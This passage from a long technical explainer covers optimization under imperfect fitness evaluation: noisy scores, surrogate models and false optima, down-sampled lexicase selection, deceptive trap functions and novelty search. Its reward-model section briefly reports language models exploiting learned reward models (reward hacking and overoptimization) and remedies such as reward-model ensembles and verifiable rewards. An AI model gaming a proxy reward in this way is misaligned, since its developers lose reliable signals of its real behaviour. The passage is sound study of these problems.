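| Different noise in different regions | Exponential for any number of measurements | Ineffective |

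In the third row, every string has the same average score. With 100 bits, a string of 90 ones scores 90 or 110, and a string of 60 ones scores 60 or 140. Averaging therefore removes the only useful information, that the better string scores higher among true readings. A population can use this information because the algorithm deletes the lowest-scoring member. False readings are always above 100, so the lowest score is nearly always a true reading. The best string can be deleted only if every other member gets a false reading at the same time, which happens about once in 500 generations with ten members.

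The second row seems to contradict Rattray and Shapiro, who removed the effect of normally distributed noise by enlarging the population. The results differ because the selection rules differ. Rattray and Shapiro used weak Boltzmann selection, which lets every member contribute, so errors cancel across the population. The algorithm in the table deletes only the lowest-scoring member. When the noise is large, that is usually the member whose score the noise lowered most, regardless of population size.

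Noise can even be useful. Sudholt analysed a landscape with a general upward slope interrupted by many small peaks. A hill climber with exact scores almost certainly gets stuck on a peak. Noise blurs the peaks and lets the climber follow the slope, so averaging the noise away would make the search fail.

### Keeping the first score

When the (1+1) algorithm compares a child with its parent, it can measure the parent again or reuse the stored score. In almost all the theory it measures again, because a lucky stored score might mislead the search for a long time. On LeadingOnes, however, measuring again makes the algorithm perform much worse.

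Sudholt proved that, with re-evaluation, the running time is about $n^2 \cdot e^{c\,pn^2}$, where $c$ is a constant, when one-bit noise occurs with a small probability $p$. The running time stays polynomial only if $p$ is at most on the order of $(\log n)/n^2$. For 512 bits, that is about one noisy evaluation in 40,000.

The algorithm is so fragile because one bad reading of the parent can undo much of the search's progress. Suppose the parent has 400 leading ones and the evaluator misreads the tenth bit, so that the parent scores 9. A child that has lost its fiftieth bit scores 49 and replaces it. The other 399 bits are still correct, but repairing the fiftieth takes on the order of $n$ attempts, and meanwhile mutations scramble the bits after it without affecting the score. The search takes about $n^2$ steps even without noise, so it needs about that many steps in a row with hardly any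 misreadings.

Producing more children per generation makes such accidents rarer. Sudholt showed that with at least $3.42\log n$ children, the algorithm tolerates much more noise, because at least one child is probably an exact copy of the parent and has its fitness measured correctly.

Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved that simply keeping the first score does better still. If each mutation flips one bit and the evaluator misreads one bit with probability $q$, the expected number of steps is at most

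$$\frac{(1+q)\,n^2}{(1-q)^2}$$

plus a small constant that depends on $q$. At $q = 0.5$ this is $6n^2$, compared with $n^2$ for the same bound without noise. A constant share of evaluations can be wrong, and the time still grows only as $n^2$.

Whether a stored score is too high or too low, the search recovers about as fast as it makes ordinary progress. A child gets an inflated score only if it has a zero at exactly the position that the evaluator misreads, which has probability at most $q/n$. The score then equals the true score of a string one flip away. Each step has probability at least $(1-q)/n$ of producing that string and evaluating it correctly. Until then, the inflated score also keeps worse children out. If the stored score is too low, an ordinary child that is scored correctly soon replaces the parent. Because the parent is never re-evaluated, it can't suffer the later misreading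 that makes the version with re-evaluation fail.

Antipov and Doerr checked this with 128 runs per setting on strings of up to 512 bits, with noise that could flip any number of bits. At the highest noise level, about 63% of evaluations contained at least one misread bit, which is more than their proof covers. The version that kept its scores found the optimum within $100n^2$ steps in all but one run, which succeeded when they let it continue. On 512 bits, the re-evaluating version reached less than 10% of the maximum score on average, and it used two evaluations per step instead of one.

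They expect the result to extend to other problems if mutation varies candidates more than the noise varies scores, because a nearby candidate can then really achieve an inflated score. A known counterexample is an ant colony optimizer, a related method that builds routes from simulated trails, searching for the shortest path when traffic delays are random. It essentially fails without re-evaluation because a route that is usually slow but occasionally fast can set a record that a reliably better route doesn't beat.

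### Partial tests in genetic programming

Genetic programming offers practical evidence for trying more candidates. It usually scores programs on a set of training cases, each an input with a desired output, and running every program on every case takes most of the computing time. Random down-sampling tests programs on only a random subset of the cases, redrawn each generation. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) explains that with 10% of the cases, the same amount of computation allows ten times as many generations or a population ten times as large.

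Researchers have mostly combined down-sampling with lexicase selection, which compares programs on one case at a time instead of adding the results into one score. To choose a parent, it shuffles the cases and keeps only the programs that do best on the first case. It then keeps the best of those on the second case, and so on until one program remains or the cases run out. A program that solves a few rare cases can therefore become a parent despite a poor average.

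In *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection* (2021), Helmuth and Spector ran the most extensive benchmark of the method up to that time and confirmed that it helps when given the same total computation. They found evidence against three proposed explanations for the gain: more generations, the changing mix of cases, and less overfitting. They concluded that the main benefit comes from examining more programs, each less thoroughly, a trade-off that Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette had described in 1988.

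Down-sampling also helps without lexicase selection. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) compared selection rules on symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits data. Tournament selection on the full set of cases did significantly worse than a version of lexicase selection for numerical errors. With down-sampling, tournament selection did as well as that version at all noise levels.

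A subset can leave out the one case that tests an unusual input. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes that this usually does little harm, because most training sets contain many cases that test the same behaviour. It matters more when cases are not interchangeable. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) used an artificial problem built to measure how well a selection rule explores many separate paths. Each setting had a budget of 2.5 billion case evaluations, so runs using 1% of the cases lasted 5 million generations and runs using all of them lasted 50,000. Any amount of down-sampling made the result significantly worse, probably because specialists often faced a subset without the cases they were good at, and so died out. When the saved evaluations went into a larger population instead of more generations, down-sampling did better at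 first, but full testing later overtook it.

Down-sampling also relies on drawing a new subset of cases each generation. If a run used the same tenth of the cases throughout, a program that happened to do well on them would keep its advantage, and the error would be systematic. AI systems that reuse one evaluation set have the same problem.

### What decides the choice

Once an experimenter knows that the average score ranks candidates correctly, repeated measurement is safe and the question is only what it costs.

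The total effort includes producing candidates as well as measuring them. The example with 64 measurements assumed that producing candidates took no effort, and measuring each one four times was best. If producing a candidate takes as much effort as four measurements, the best plan is to measure seven candidates five times each. Candidates are therefore worth measuring more times when they are hard to produce than when a program can generate them with almost no effort.

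The number of measurements can vary from pair to pair. Telling two candidates apart takes a number of measurements proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their true fitness, so a gap of 1 needs 25 times as many as a gap of 5. Adaptive sampling starts with a few measurements and adds more only while the comparison remains unclear. Qian and colleagues proved that it can succeed where every fixed number of measurements fails, as in the last row of the table. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) applies the same $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ scaling to evolutionary algorithms whose candidates come from a generative model.

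Whether to store a score depends on how large a lucky error can be. On LeadingOnes, the search can catch up with an inflated score. But if a fault in the evaluator occasionally adds 100 points on a 100-bit OneMax problem, a parent with 60 ones might hold a stored score of 160. No child can reach that score without a fault of its own, so the search stops. Measuring the parent again would expose the error. The running average that Liu and colleagues tested is a compromise, because each new measurement of the parent dilutes a lucky one without discarding the earlier evidence. It also saved many evaluations on long strings.

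## What happens when a learned model supplies the score?

Some evaluations take so long that an experimenter can't run one for every candidate. At ten hours per airflow simulation, evolving 100 wing designs for 80 generations would take about nine years. Engineers therefore train a surrogate model on a limited number of simulations and let the algorithm select designs using the model's predictions. They usually run more simulations during the search to correct those predictions.

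### Sample, fit, search, evaluate, refit

Lim (2009), in *Evolutionary Optimization for Computationally Expensive Problems*, gives a generic version of the algorithm. A simplified form is:

```
data = a first set of designs, each with its simulated score
repeat
    model = surrogate fitted to data
    candidates = designs evolved to score well on the model
    chosen = a few of the candidates
    for each x in chosen
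        add x and simulate(x) to data
until no simulations are left
return the design in data with the best simulated score
```

Only the line that calls `simulate` is slow. Researchers call each such run a true evaluation.

Suppose an engineer wants to find the angle at which a wing produces the most lift.

1. The engineer simulates the wing at 0, 4 and 8 degrees and gets lifts of 3, 7 and 11.
2. A straight line fits these results exactly, so the engineer uses it as the surrogate.
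3. The algorithm searches for the highest predicted lift. The line keeps rising, so the search ends at the steepest angle allowed, 20 degrees, where the prediction is 23.
4. The engineer simulates that angle. This wing stalls at about 15 degrees and loses lift beyond that, so the simulated lift is only 10.
5. The engineer refits the model. A parabola fitted to all four results peaks near 13.5 degrees, which is the next angle to simulate.

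The angle of 20 degrees was a false optimum, a point that is best according to the surrogate but not according to the original fitness function. Jin warns in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that an algorithm which selects only on an approximate model is very likely to converge to a false optimum. Checking the line against the first three results would not have helped, because it matched them perfectly. A search for the highest prediction tends to end where the model overestimates fitness, often far from any data.

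More data would help, but a design with many parameters needs a lot of it. A quadratic model of $n$ parameters has $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ coefficients and needs at least that many simulations. For 30 parameters, this is 496 simulations, or almost seven months of computing at ten hours each, and the real landscape may not be quadratic.

Some surrogates also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The most common is the Gaussian process, also called kriging, which assumes that similar designs have similar scores. In the simplest case there is one simulated design with score $y$, and designs in general have mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If a new design's score has correlation $r$ with that of the simulated one, then

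$$\text{prediction} = \beta + r\,(y-\beta), \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The correlation falls towards zero as the designs become less alike. With $\beta = 6$, $\sigma = 4$ and $y = 10$, a close neighbour with $r = 0.9$ gets a prediction of 9.6 with standard deviation 1.7. A distant design with $r = 0.1$ gets 6.4 with standard deviation 4.0. Its prediction is close to the mean, and its uncertainty is nearly as large as it would be with no data.

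### Evolution control

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) ran an evolution strategy with a surrogate on two benchmark problems and found that it converged to the wrong point when the model had false optima. Their remedy was evolution control, which mixes true evaluations into the run. Individual-based control gives true evaluations to some candidates in every generation, while generation-based control gives them to all candidates but only in some generations. With a population of 100, evaluating ten candidates per generation takes as many true evaluations as evaluating all 100 in every tenth generation.

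Under individual-based control, the engineer still has to choose which ten candidates to simulate. Jin and Branke report that choosing those with the highest predictions worked better than choosing at random. The wing example suggests why. A false optimum has a high prediction, so simulating the candidates with the highest predictions exposes it quickly, while a random check will probably miss it. But choosing by highest prediction does little to find good designs whose predictions are too low. Simulating the candidates with the most uncertain predictions helps find those, and a rule that combined high predictions with high uncertainty did better than either criterion alone.

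Generation-based control suits engineers who can run many simulations in parallel. Its weakness is that the model goes uncorrected between checks, and a fixed schedule can make the search oscillate strongly when model errors are large. Adaptive schedules check more often when the model has been predicting badly. Lim's algorithm uses a related rule, the trust region, which limits how far a search on the model may move from a known design. After each true evaluation it computes

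$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual improvement}}{\text{predicted improvement}}.$$

If $\rho$ is at most 0.25, the algorithm cuts the permitted distance to a quarter of its current value. If $\rho$ is above 0.75 and the search had reached the limit, the algorithm doubles the distance. In the wing example, the model predicted an improvement of 12 but the lift fell by 1, so the next search would stay much closer to 8 degrees.

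It is unclear how many evaluations need to use the true fitness function. In one set of experiments that Jin and Branke describe, the algorithm converged correctly every time only if more than half did. Another method grouped similar candidates and used the true function only on a representative of each group. It usually converged correctly with 30% true evaluations. Lim cites a study in which 10% was enough. These experiments used different problems and models, so none of the percentages is a general rule. Lim also proves that a genetic algorithm with a surrogate eventually finds the optimum, but the proof assumes that mutation can produce any design and gives no limit on how long the search takes.

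Pre-selection is a safer use of a surrogate. The algorithm produces more offspring than it needs, discards those with poor predictions, and simulates the rest before picking parents. A false optimum can waste simulations, but it can't become a parent on its prediction alone. Jin makes a similar point about using models to guide mutation and crossover. These steps are normally random, so even an inaccurate model should usually improve on them, although it may save few simulations.

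### When a wrong model finds better designs

Surrogate error can help a search as well as harm it. *Curse and Blessing of Uncertainty in Evolutionary Algorithm Using Approximation* (Ong, Zhou and Lim, 2006) describes both effects. An inaccurate model can make the search stall or converge to a false optimum, but it can also smooth away small peaks and dips that would trap a search on the exact score.

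Lim later tested this by comparing real surrogates with an imaginary perfect one. In the perfect version, the algorithm used the exact score wherever it would have used a model, and Lim counted only the evaluations a real surrogate would have needed. Any difference between the two versions was therefore due to model error. Each of the ten test problems had 30 parameters, and each run had 8,000 true evaluations.

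On the Rosenbrock function, a smooth curved valley, the perfect surrogate did better than all the real ones, so model error hurt the search. The real surrogates still helped a lot, reaching average final errors of 30 to 67, compared with 410 for the same genetic algorithm without a surrogate.

On the Ackley function, a broad bowl covered in small dips, every real surrogate did better than a perfect one that returned the exact score. A quadratic model did best, with a final error of 1.4, compared with 12.4 for the plain genetic algorithm. A local search on the exact score stops in the nearest dip. A quadratic is too smooth to fit the dips and captures only the bowl, so a search on it moves towards the middle. Random noise can similarly help a hill climber get past small peaks.

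No single type of model was best on all ten problems, and an engineer seldom knows in advance which will suit a new problem. Lim's algorithm therefore ran two searches from each candidate, one on a weighted average of three models and one on a smooth quadratic, and kept whichever design had the better true score. It beat the perfect surrogate on eight of the ten problems. This success depended on true evaluations, because without them the algorithm could not have identified the better design.

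### Choosing the next true evaluation

Suppose the best design so far has a true score of 10 and one candidate is to be simulated next. The surrogate predicts 14 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 6, and 11 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Driven Evolutionary Optimization*, list the usual rules for combining a prediction with its uncertainty. The best known is expected improvement, the average amount by which the candidate will beat the current best, counting a failure as zero. If the prediction is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the current best is $f^*$, then

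$$\text{EI} = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 14 | 11 |
| Standard deviation | 6 | 1 |
| Expected improvement | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Probability of beating 10 | 75% | 84% |
| Prediction plus one deviation | 20 | 12 |
| Prediction minus one deviation | 8 | 10 |

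Expected improvement strongly favours A because the gain may be large, and if A turns out badly, the engineer has lost one simulation and still has the design that scores 10. B is more likely to improve on that design, but probably only by a little.

The lower confidence bound is a simpler rule that uses the prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Its name causes confusion because the bound is optimistic when lower scores are better and cautious when higher scores are better. Engineers often minimize something, such as drag, and choosing the candidate with the lowest bound then encourages exploration. When higher scores are better, the optimistic estimate is the prediction plus that multiple, which also favours A, by 20 to 12. The lower bound favours B, by 10 to 8.

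### Offline optimization

The cautious estimate matters when no true evaluation remains and the engineer must choose whether to build A or B from the prediction alone, because they can no longer discard a bad design and keep the old one. Counting results of 10 or more as zero, the average shortfall below 10 is 0.9 for A and 0.08 for B.

Still, A has the higher average, so an engineer who believed the model and cared only about the average would build A. A stronger reason for caution is that a search has picked these predictions from many others. Suppose the search covers 1,000 unfamiliar designs that are all truly worth 0 and 1,000 familiar designs that are all truly worth 10. The prediction errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 6 for the unfamiliar designs and 1 for the familiar ones. The highest prediction will be about 19 among the unfamiliar designs and 13 among the familiar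 ones, so the engineer will build a worthless design. If the engineer subtracts one standard deviation from every prediction, the best unfamiliar design still has the higher score, 13 to 12. Subtracting two standard deviations puts the familiar design ahead, 11 to 7. With only ten designs of each kind, the highest predictions would be about 9 and 12, and the engineer would choose correctly without any correction. An engineer using an uncorrected model therefore needs to be more cautious when the search covers more designs.

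Jin and colleagues call a problem offline when the algorithm can't obtain new data during the search. One of their cases is a blast furnace with eight objectives, for which the only data were noisy production records. Engineers smoothed these records before fitting the model. Another case is a furnace for fused magnesium with very few records, for which they generated synthetic data from a simple polynomial. Smoothing and simple models can stop a surrogate from fitting chance patterns in the data. But synthetic data contain no new measurements of the furnace, so they can't correct an error that the polynomial shares with the surrogate.

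Setting aside some of the records as a test isn't enough either, because it measures accuracy on designs like those in the records, and the search may end far from all of them. Jin and colleagues concede that an offline solution is hard to validate before someone uses it.

### Reward models

People can also be impractical as evaluators. Jin's survey mentions evolved art and music, where someone has to judge each candidate and soon gets tired. Some researchers therefore trained a model to predict that person's judgments, and in the examples Jin cites, they selected candidates using the model alone. Developers of language models later did something similar on a much larger scale when they trained reward models on people's preferences.

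Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimization against such a model goes too far. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its judgements. As they optimized against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest, the large model's score approximately followed

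$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the language model would normally write. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Halving $\beta$, which describes how quickly the error grows, doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

These older experiments used small models and kept the reward model fixed during optimization, which made the problem offline. Developers have since used remedies that resemble those of surrogate-assisted evolution. The first is to update the reward model. Researchers at Anthropic had already reported in 2022 that they retrained their reward models about weekly on fresh human comparisons, which is a form of evolution control.

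A second remedy is to optimize a cautious estimate of the score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and optimized either the lowest of their scores or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. This nearly eliminated the decline from overoptimization when they selected the best of many answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistake, which a penalty for disagreement does not correct.

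The third remedy is to stop using a learned score where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek did this for mathematics and code when it trained its R1 model, published in 2025, because a learned reward could be exploited. It still used reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, after finding that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

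### Two studies from 2026

Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, compared a wide search using a quick score with much narrower ones. The searches looked for short programs that alter training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them, to make an image classifier more accurate. The quick score was the classifier's accuracy after one pass through the training data. Although this score comes from a shortened test rather than a learned model, it can mislead a search in the same way. The researchers then retrained the classifier for 20 passes with each of the ten best programs from each search.

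The brute-force search tried 6,000 random combinations of standard operations. Two language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and OlympicCoder, wrote ten programs each. The researchers also fine-tuned both models on pairs of programs ordered by the low-compute score, and each tuned model wrote 270 programs. The table gives each search's best accuracy on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

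| Source of candidates | Number | CIFAR-10, 1 pass | CIFAR-10, 20 passes | CIFAR-100, 1 pass | CIFAR-100, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 6,000 | 61.2% | 81.2% | 26.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen | 10 | 51.4% | 81.4% | 16.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen, tuned | 270 | 59.7% | 88.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 47.1% | 87.3% | 16.3% | 54.4% |
| OlympicCoder, tuned | 270 | 59.0% | 86.3% | 24.5% | 48.7% |

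On CIFAR-10, brute-force search had the highest surrogate score and the lowest accuracy after retraining, as did the averages over its ten retrained candidates. Across all the retrained candidates, the correlation between surrogate score and retrained accuracy was about zero on both sets of photographs. On a third set, images of house numbers, the correlation was 0.76, and brute-force search came in the middle on both measures.

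Shrestha and colleagues attribute the error to searching so many candidates, because the best of thousands of noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate. But their own data suggest that noise was a small part of the error. When they scored all 6,000 CIFAR-10 candidates again with a different network, the two sets of one-pass scores had a correlation of 0.85. The one-pass scores were repeatable, but they favoured mild alterations, because strong ones slow learning at first and help later. Averaging repeated one-pass runs would not have removed that bias.

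The study also can't separate the effect of searching more candidates from the effect of the candidates' quality. If the surrogate score were merely uninformative, selecting on it would give an average brute-force candidate, and brute force could still come last because the language models wrote better programs. Retraining a random sample of the 6,000 would have settled this, but the researchers didn't do this. They also trained each classifier only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

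The tuned models on CIFAR-100 allow a more direct comparison because each can be measured against its untuned version. Tuning Qwen on the surrogate score raised that score from 16.5% to 24.6% but lowered accuracy after retraining from 58.3% to 49.1%. OlympicCoder's surrogate score also rose and its accuracy after retraining also fell. The tuned versions wrote more candidates, so this test is imperfect too, but the developers would have seen only an improvement if they had checked only the surrogate score.

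*InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ran the same evolutionary search with a true score and with a proxy. A language model rewrote programs that estimate causal effects, such as how much a training course raises someone's earnings. Real data never contain the true answer, because nobody can both take the course and skip it, so the paper used benchmarks with simulated outcomes, where the answer is known. Some runs selected programs by their true error. Others used a proxy that estimated the missing outcomes from the observed data and scored programs largely by how closely they agreed with those estimates. The proxy stayed fixed, so a program could lose points for a correct answer if the proxy's estimates were wrong.

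The proxy failed most clearly on the ACIC 2016 benchmark. Programs evolved on the proxy had an average error of 2.04, compared with 1.01 for programs evolved on the true score and 1.28 for a standard method. No proxy run beat the standard method. On the two benchmarks about infant health and job training, programs evolved on the proxy had a lower average error than the standard method, but a higher one than programs evolved on the true score.

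On the fourth benchmark, ACIC 2022, the proxy runs had a lower average error, 19.7 compared with 22.6. The difference is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. But a proxy could do as well as the true score when the true score comes from a small sample, because a search can overfit that sample too.

These results matched how closely the proxy tracked the true score. The correlation was 0.97 on infant health, 0.77 on job training and 0.50 on ACIC 2016, where the search produced programs worse than a method already available in a software library. Wang and colleagues could calculate these correlations only because the benchmarks supplied the true answers. On real data, an experimenter would see the proxy score rise in all three cases and would have no correlations to distinguish them.

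## How can a correct score lead search away from the goal?

Search can miss the best solution even when it uses the true score instead of a faulty proxy. This can happen when the problem is deceptive, meaning that step-by-step improvements in score lead away from the best solution, as they did in the first section's eight-bit example.

### A trap in five bits

Theorists study deception with trap functions. In a simple one, a block of five bits scores 5 if all are ones, and otherwise 4 minus the number of ones.

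| Ones in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The best block is 11111. The block 01010 scores 2. Turning one of its ones into a zero raises the score to 3, while turning a zero into a one lowers it to 1. Selection therefore leads from 01010 to a block such as 00010 and then to 00000, which scores 4. No single change improves 00000, and 11111 is five changes away. The search can reach 11111 in one step only from a block with four ones, and even there, four of the five possible steps raise the score by moving away from 11111.

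Twenty of these blocks joined make a string of 100 bits, scored by adding up the block scores, so the best string scores 100. A random string scores about 34 on average. A hill climber that flips one random bit at a time and keeps every improvement ends with about one block in sixteen at 11111 and the rest at 00000, for a score of about 81. The score more than doubles while the number of ones falls from about 50 to about 6.

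Standard mutation flips each bit with probability 1/100, so it can escape in principle. The probability that it completes one particular block of zeros and changes nothing else is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^5\left(\tfrac{99}{100}\right)^{95} \approx 4\times10^{-11},$$

or about 4 in 100 billion. With some nineteen blocks to complete, a search that keeps only its best string would need tens of billions of mutations. Each extra bit in a block would make the wait for that block about a hundred times longer.

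### Goldberg's minimal deceptive problem

Genetic algorithms also use crossover. An early theory of why this should help, the building-block hypothesis, says that the algorithm first finds short patterns of bits with high average scores and then combines them into longer ones. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* traces the idea of deception to this theory. Bethke reasoned in 1980 that a problem should be hard if the averages for short patterns lead the algorithm to the wrong long ones, and David Goldberg introduced the term "deceptive" in 1987.

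The trap has this property at every length below five. The table shows the score with some bits of a block fixed, averaged over all settings of the others.

| Bits fixed | Average score if they are zeros | Average score if they are ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Goldberg's 1987 paper dealt with the smallest possible case, the "minimal deceptive problem", which has two bits. Let 11 have the highest score. The averages can favour a zero in one of the two positions but never in both. That would require

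$$f_{00}+f_{01} > f_{10}+f_{11} \quad\text{and}\quad f_{00}+f_{10} > f_{01}+f_{11},$$

and adding these gives $f_{00} > f_{11}$, which contradicts the assumption that 11 is best.

For example, suppose 00 scores 9, 01 scores 5, 10 scores 1 and 11 scores 10. Strings that start with a zero average 7, and those that start with a one average 5.5. Selection alone would favour 11, which has the highest score, but crossover can break it up. If nearly all other strings are 00, a rare 11 will almost always mate with a 00, and a cut between the two bits turns the pair into 10 and 01. Proportional selection multiplies the copies of 11 by only about 10/9 per generation, so they die out if crossover separates the bits in more than one mating in ten.

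How often crossover separates the two bits depends on where the experimenter put them. In a 100-bit string, a single random cut separates neighbouring bits about once in 99 matings, and bits at opposite ends every time. Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* later extended the analysis of deception to include this disruption. Other researchers built algorithms that learn which bits belong together. *The working principles of model-based GAs fall* (2025) traces this work to the effort to overcome deception. Such an algorithm could copy each five-bit block of the trap whole. A random population of 1,000 strings already contains about 31 copies of 11111 at every block, so selection would only have to favour blocks that score 5 over blocks that score 4.

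### Does deception explain what is hard?

John Grefenstette disputed the theory in "Deception Considered Harmful" (1993). According to Mitchell, he objected that the definitions average a pattern's score over all possible strings, whereas a genetic algorithm evaluates only the strings in its population, which selection has already biased.

An example from earlier work by Grefenstette and Baker shows the difference. A string scores 2 if it begins with 111, 1 if it begins with 0, and 0 otherwise. Over all strings, those that begin with 0 average 1 and those that begin with 1 average only 0.5, so the averages favor 0 as the first bit even though the best strings begin with 1. But an eighth of random strings begin with 111 and score at least twice as much as any other, so they soon fill the population. The algorithm can then test other patterns only in strings that begin with 111, and averages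 over all strings no longer describe the strings it samples. Grefenstette also gave examples of deceptive problems that genetic algorithms solve easily and non-deceptive ones that are arbitrarily hard, and concluded that deception is neither necessary nor sufficient for difficulty.

Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, examined a family of functions on which Reiko Tanese had found that genetic algorithms did surprisingly badly. Each function adds up 32 terms, and the sign of each term depends on whether a particular set of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Until every bit in a set is fixed, its term averages zero, so short patterns give no information, misleading or otherwise. In a typical run on 32-bit strings, the genetic algorithm got stuck by about generation 40 at roughly 90% of the maximum. With 128-bit strings, the terms shared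 fewer bits, and the algorithm found the optimum in 17 of 20 runs. A hill climber found it in all 20. Forrest and Mitchell blamed conflicts between overlapping terms and, to a lesser extent, the lack of information from short patterns. They add that deception is strictly a property of how a problem is encoded. A different encoding could remove it, but finding one is usually intractable.

In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, Jones and Forrest proposed a different measure, the correlation between a candidate's score and its distance from the best solution. It is −1 when the score counts ones, and about +0.6 for the trap, where higher-scoring strings tend to be farther from the goal. The measure correctly classified easy deceptive problems as easy and hard non-deceptive ones as hard. But calculating it requires knowing the best solution,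 so it is of little use as a warning on a new problem.

Grefenstette's objection refutes deception as a general theory of what makes problems hard. The 100-bit trap remains just as hard for a search that relies on mutation, because the figure of 4 in 100 billion doesn't depend on pattern averages.

### Searching for novelty instead

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use "deceptive" more loosely, for any problem on which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. This avoids the dispute about patterns, but it also means that one can't tell whether a problem is deceptive without running the search. Their remedy was to stop selecting on the score. Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones:

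1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up.
2. Find the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours, and compute the average distance to them,
$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$
3. Breed from the candidates with the highest $\rho$.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its $\rho$ exceeds a threshold.
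5. Stop when a candidate reaches the goal.

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and $k = 2$. A robot that stops at 9 metres gets a novelty of 6.5, and one that stops at 2.5 metres gets 0.5. After a few robots have stopped near 9 metres, the archive keeps later robots from scoring as novel for stopping there again. Novelty doesn't depend on the goal, which is used only in the last step.

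The first experiment evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. The ordinary score was higher the closer the robot finished to the goal. This score is correct, since no robot can score higher than one that reaches the goal, but both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the harder maze, the robot had to pass through places with much lower scores to reach the goal. Novelty search defined behaviour as the robot's final position, and the two methods otherwise had identical settings. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also gave candidates random scores. Each method had 40 runs on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

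| Selection on | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze solved | Average evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

On the hard maze, the ordinary score was no more useful than a random one. The algorithm already kept its population varied by reducing competition between dissimilar networks, so preserving variety while still selecting on the score was not enough.

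In the second, harder experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and its network sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground. Early candidates all fell over, so a score for distance favoured those that fell farthest forward. Walking needs a rhythmic leg movement, but that movement earned nothing if the robot fell sooner. Novelty search instead compared the robots' positions at one-second intervals. Over 50 runs of each method, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for selection on distance. The best single walker covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8. Novelty search's results also varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres compared with 1.04.

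### Objections to novelty search

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can work on large problems without trying everything. Many different networks produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than networks. Their algorithm also starts with small networks and adds to them gradually, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. To test the method on a larger space of behaviours, they recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which described each behaviour with 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the hard maze without a significant loss of speed.

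Novelty search does fail when new behaviour is too easy to find. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved only 5 of 100 runs. Selection on closeness to the goal solved only 2 of 100, so they argue that the ordinary score was no better. That comparison is fair, but neither method solved the maze reliably. Doncieux and colleagues hypothesise that novelty search eventually behaves like uniform sampling of the possible behaviours. If so, it will rarely reach a goal that occupies a tiny part of a very large space. Lehman and Stanley suggest shrinking the space by rewarding novelty only in candidates that meet some minimum requirement.

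The choice of behaviour measure also matters, but a coarse measure did little harm. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots in the same square as identical, novelty search took about three times as many evaluations but still solved it. Finer grids made almost no difference. When they instead used closeness to the goal as the behaviour, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That measure can't distinguish a robot in the right corridor from one in a dead end on the other side if both are equally far from the goal.

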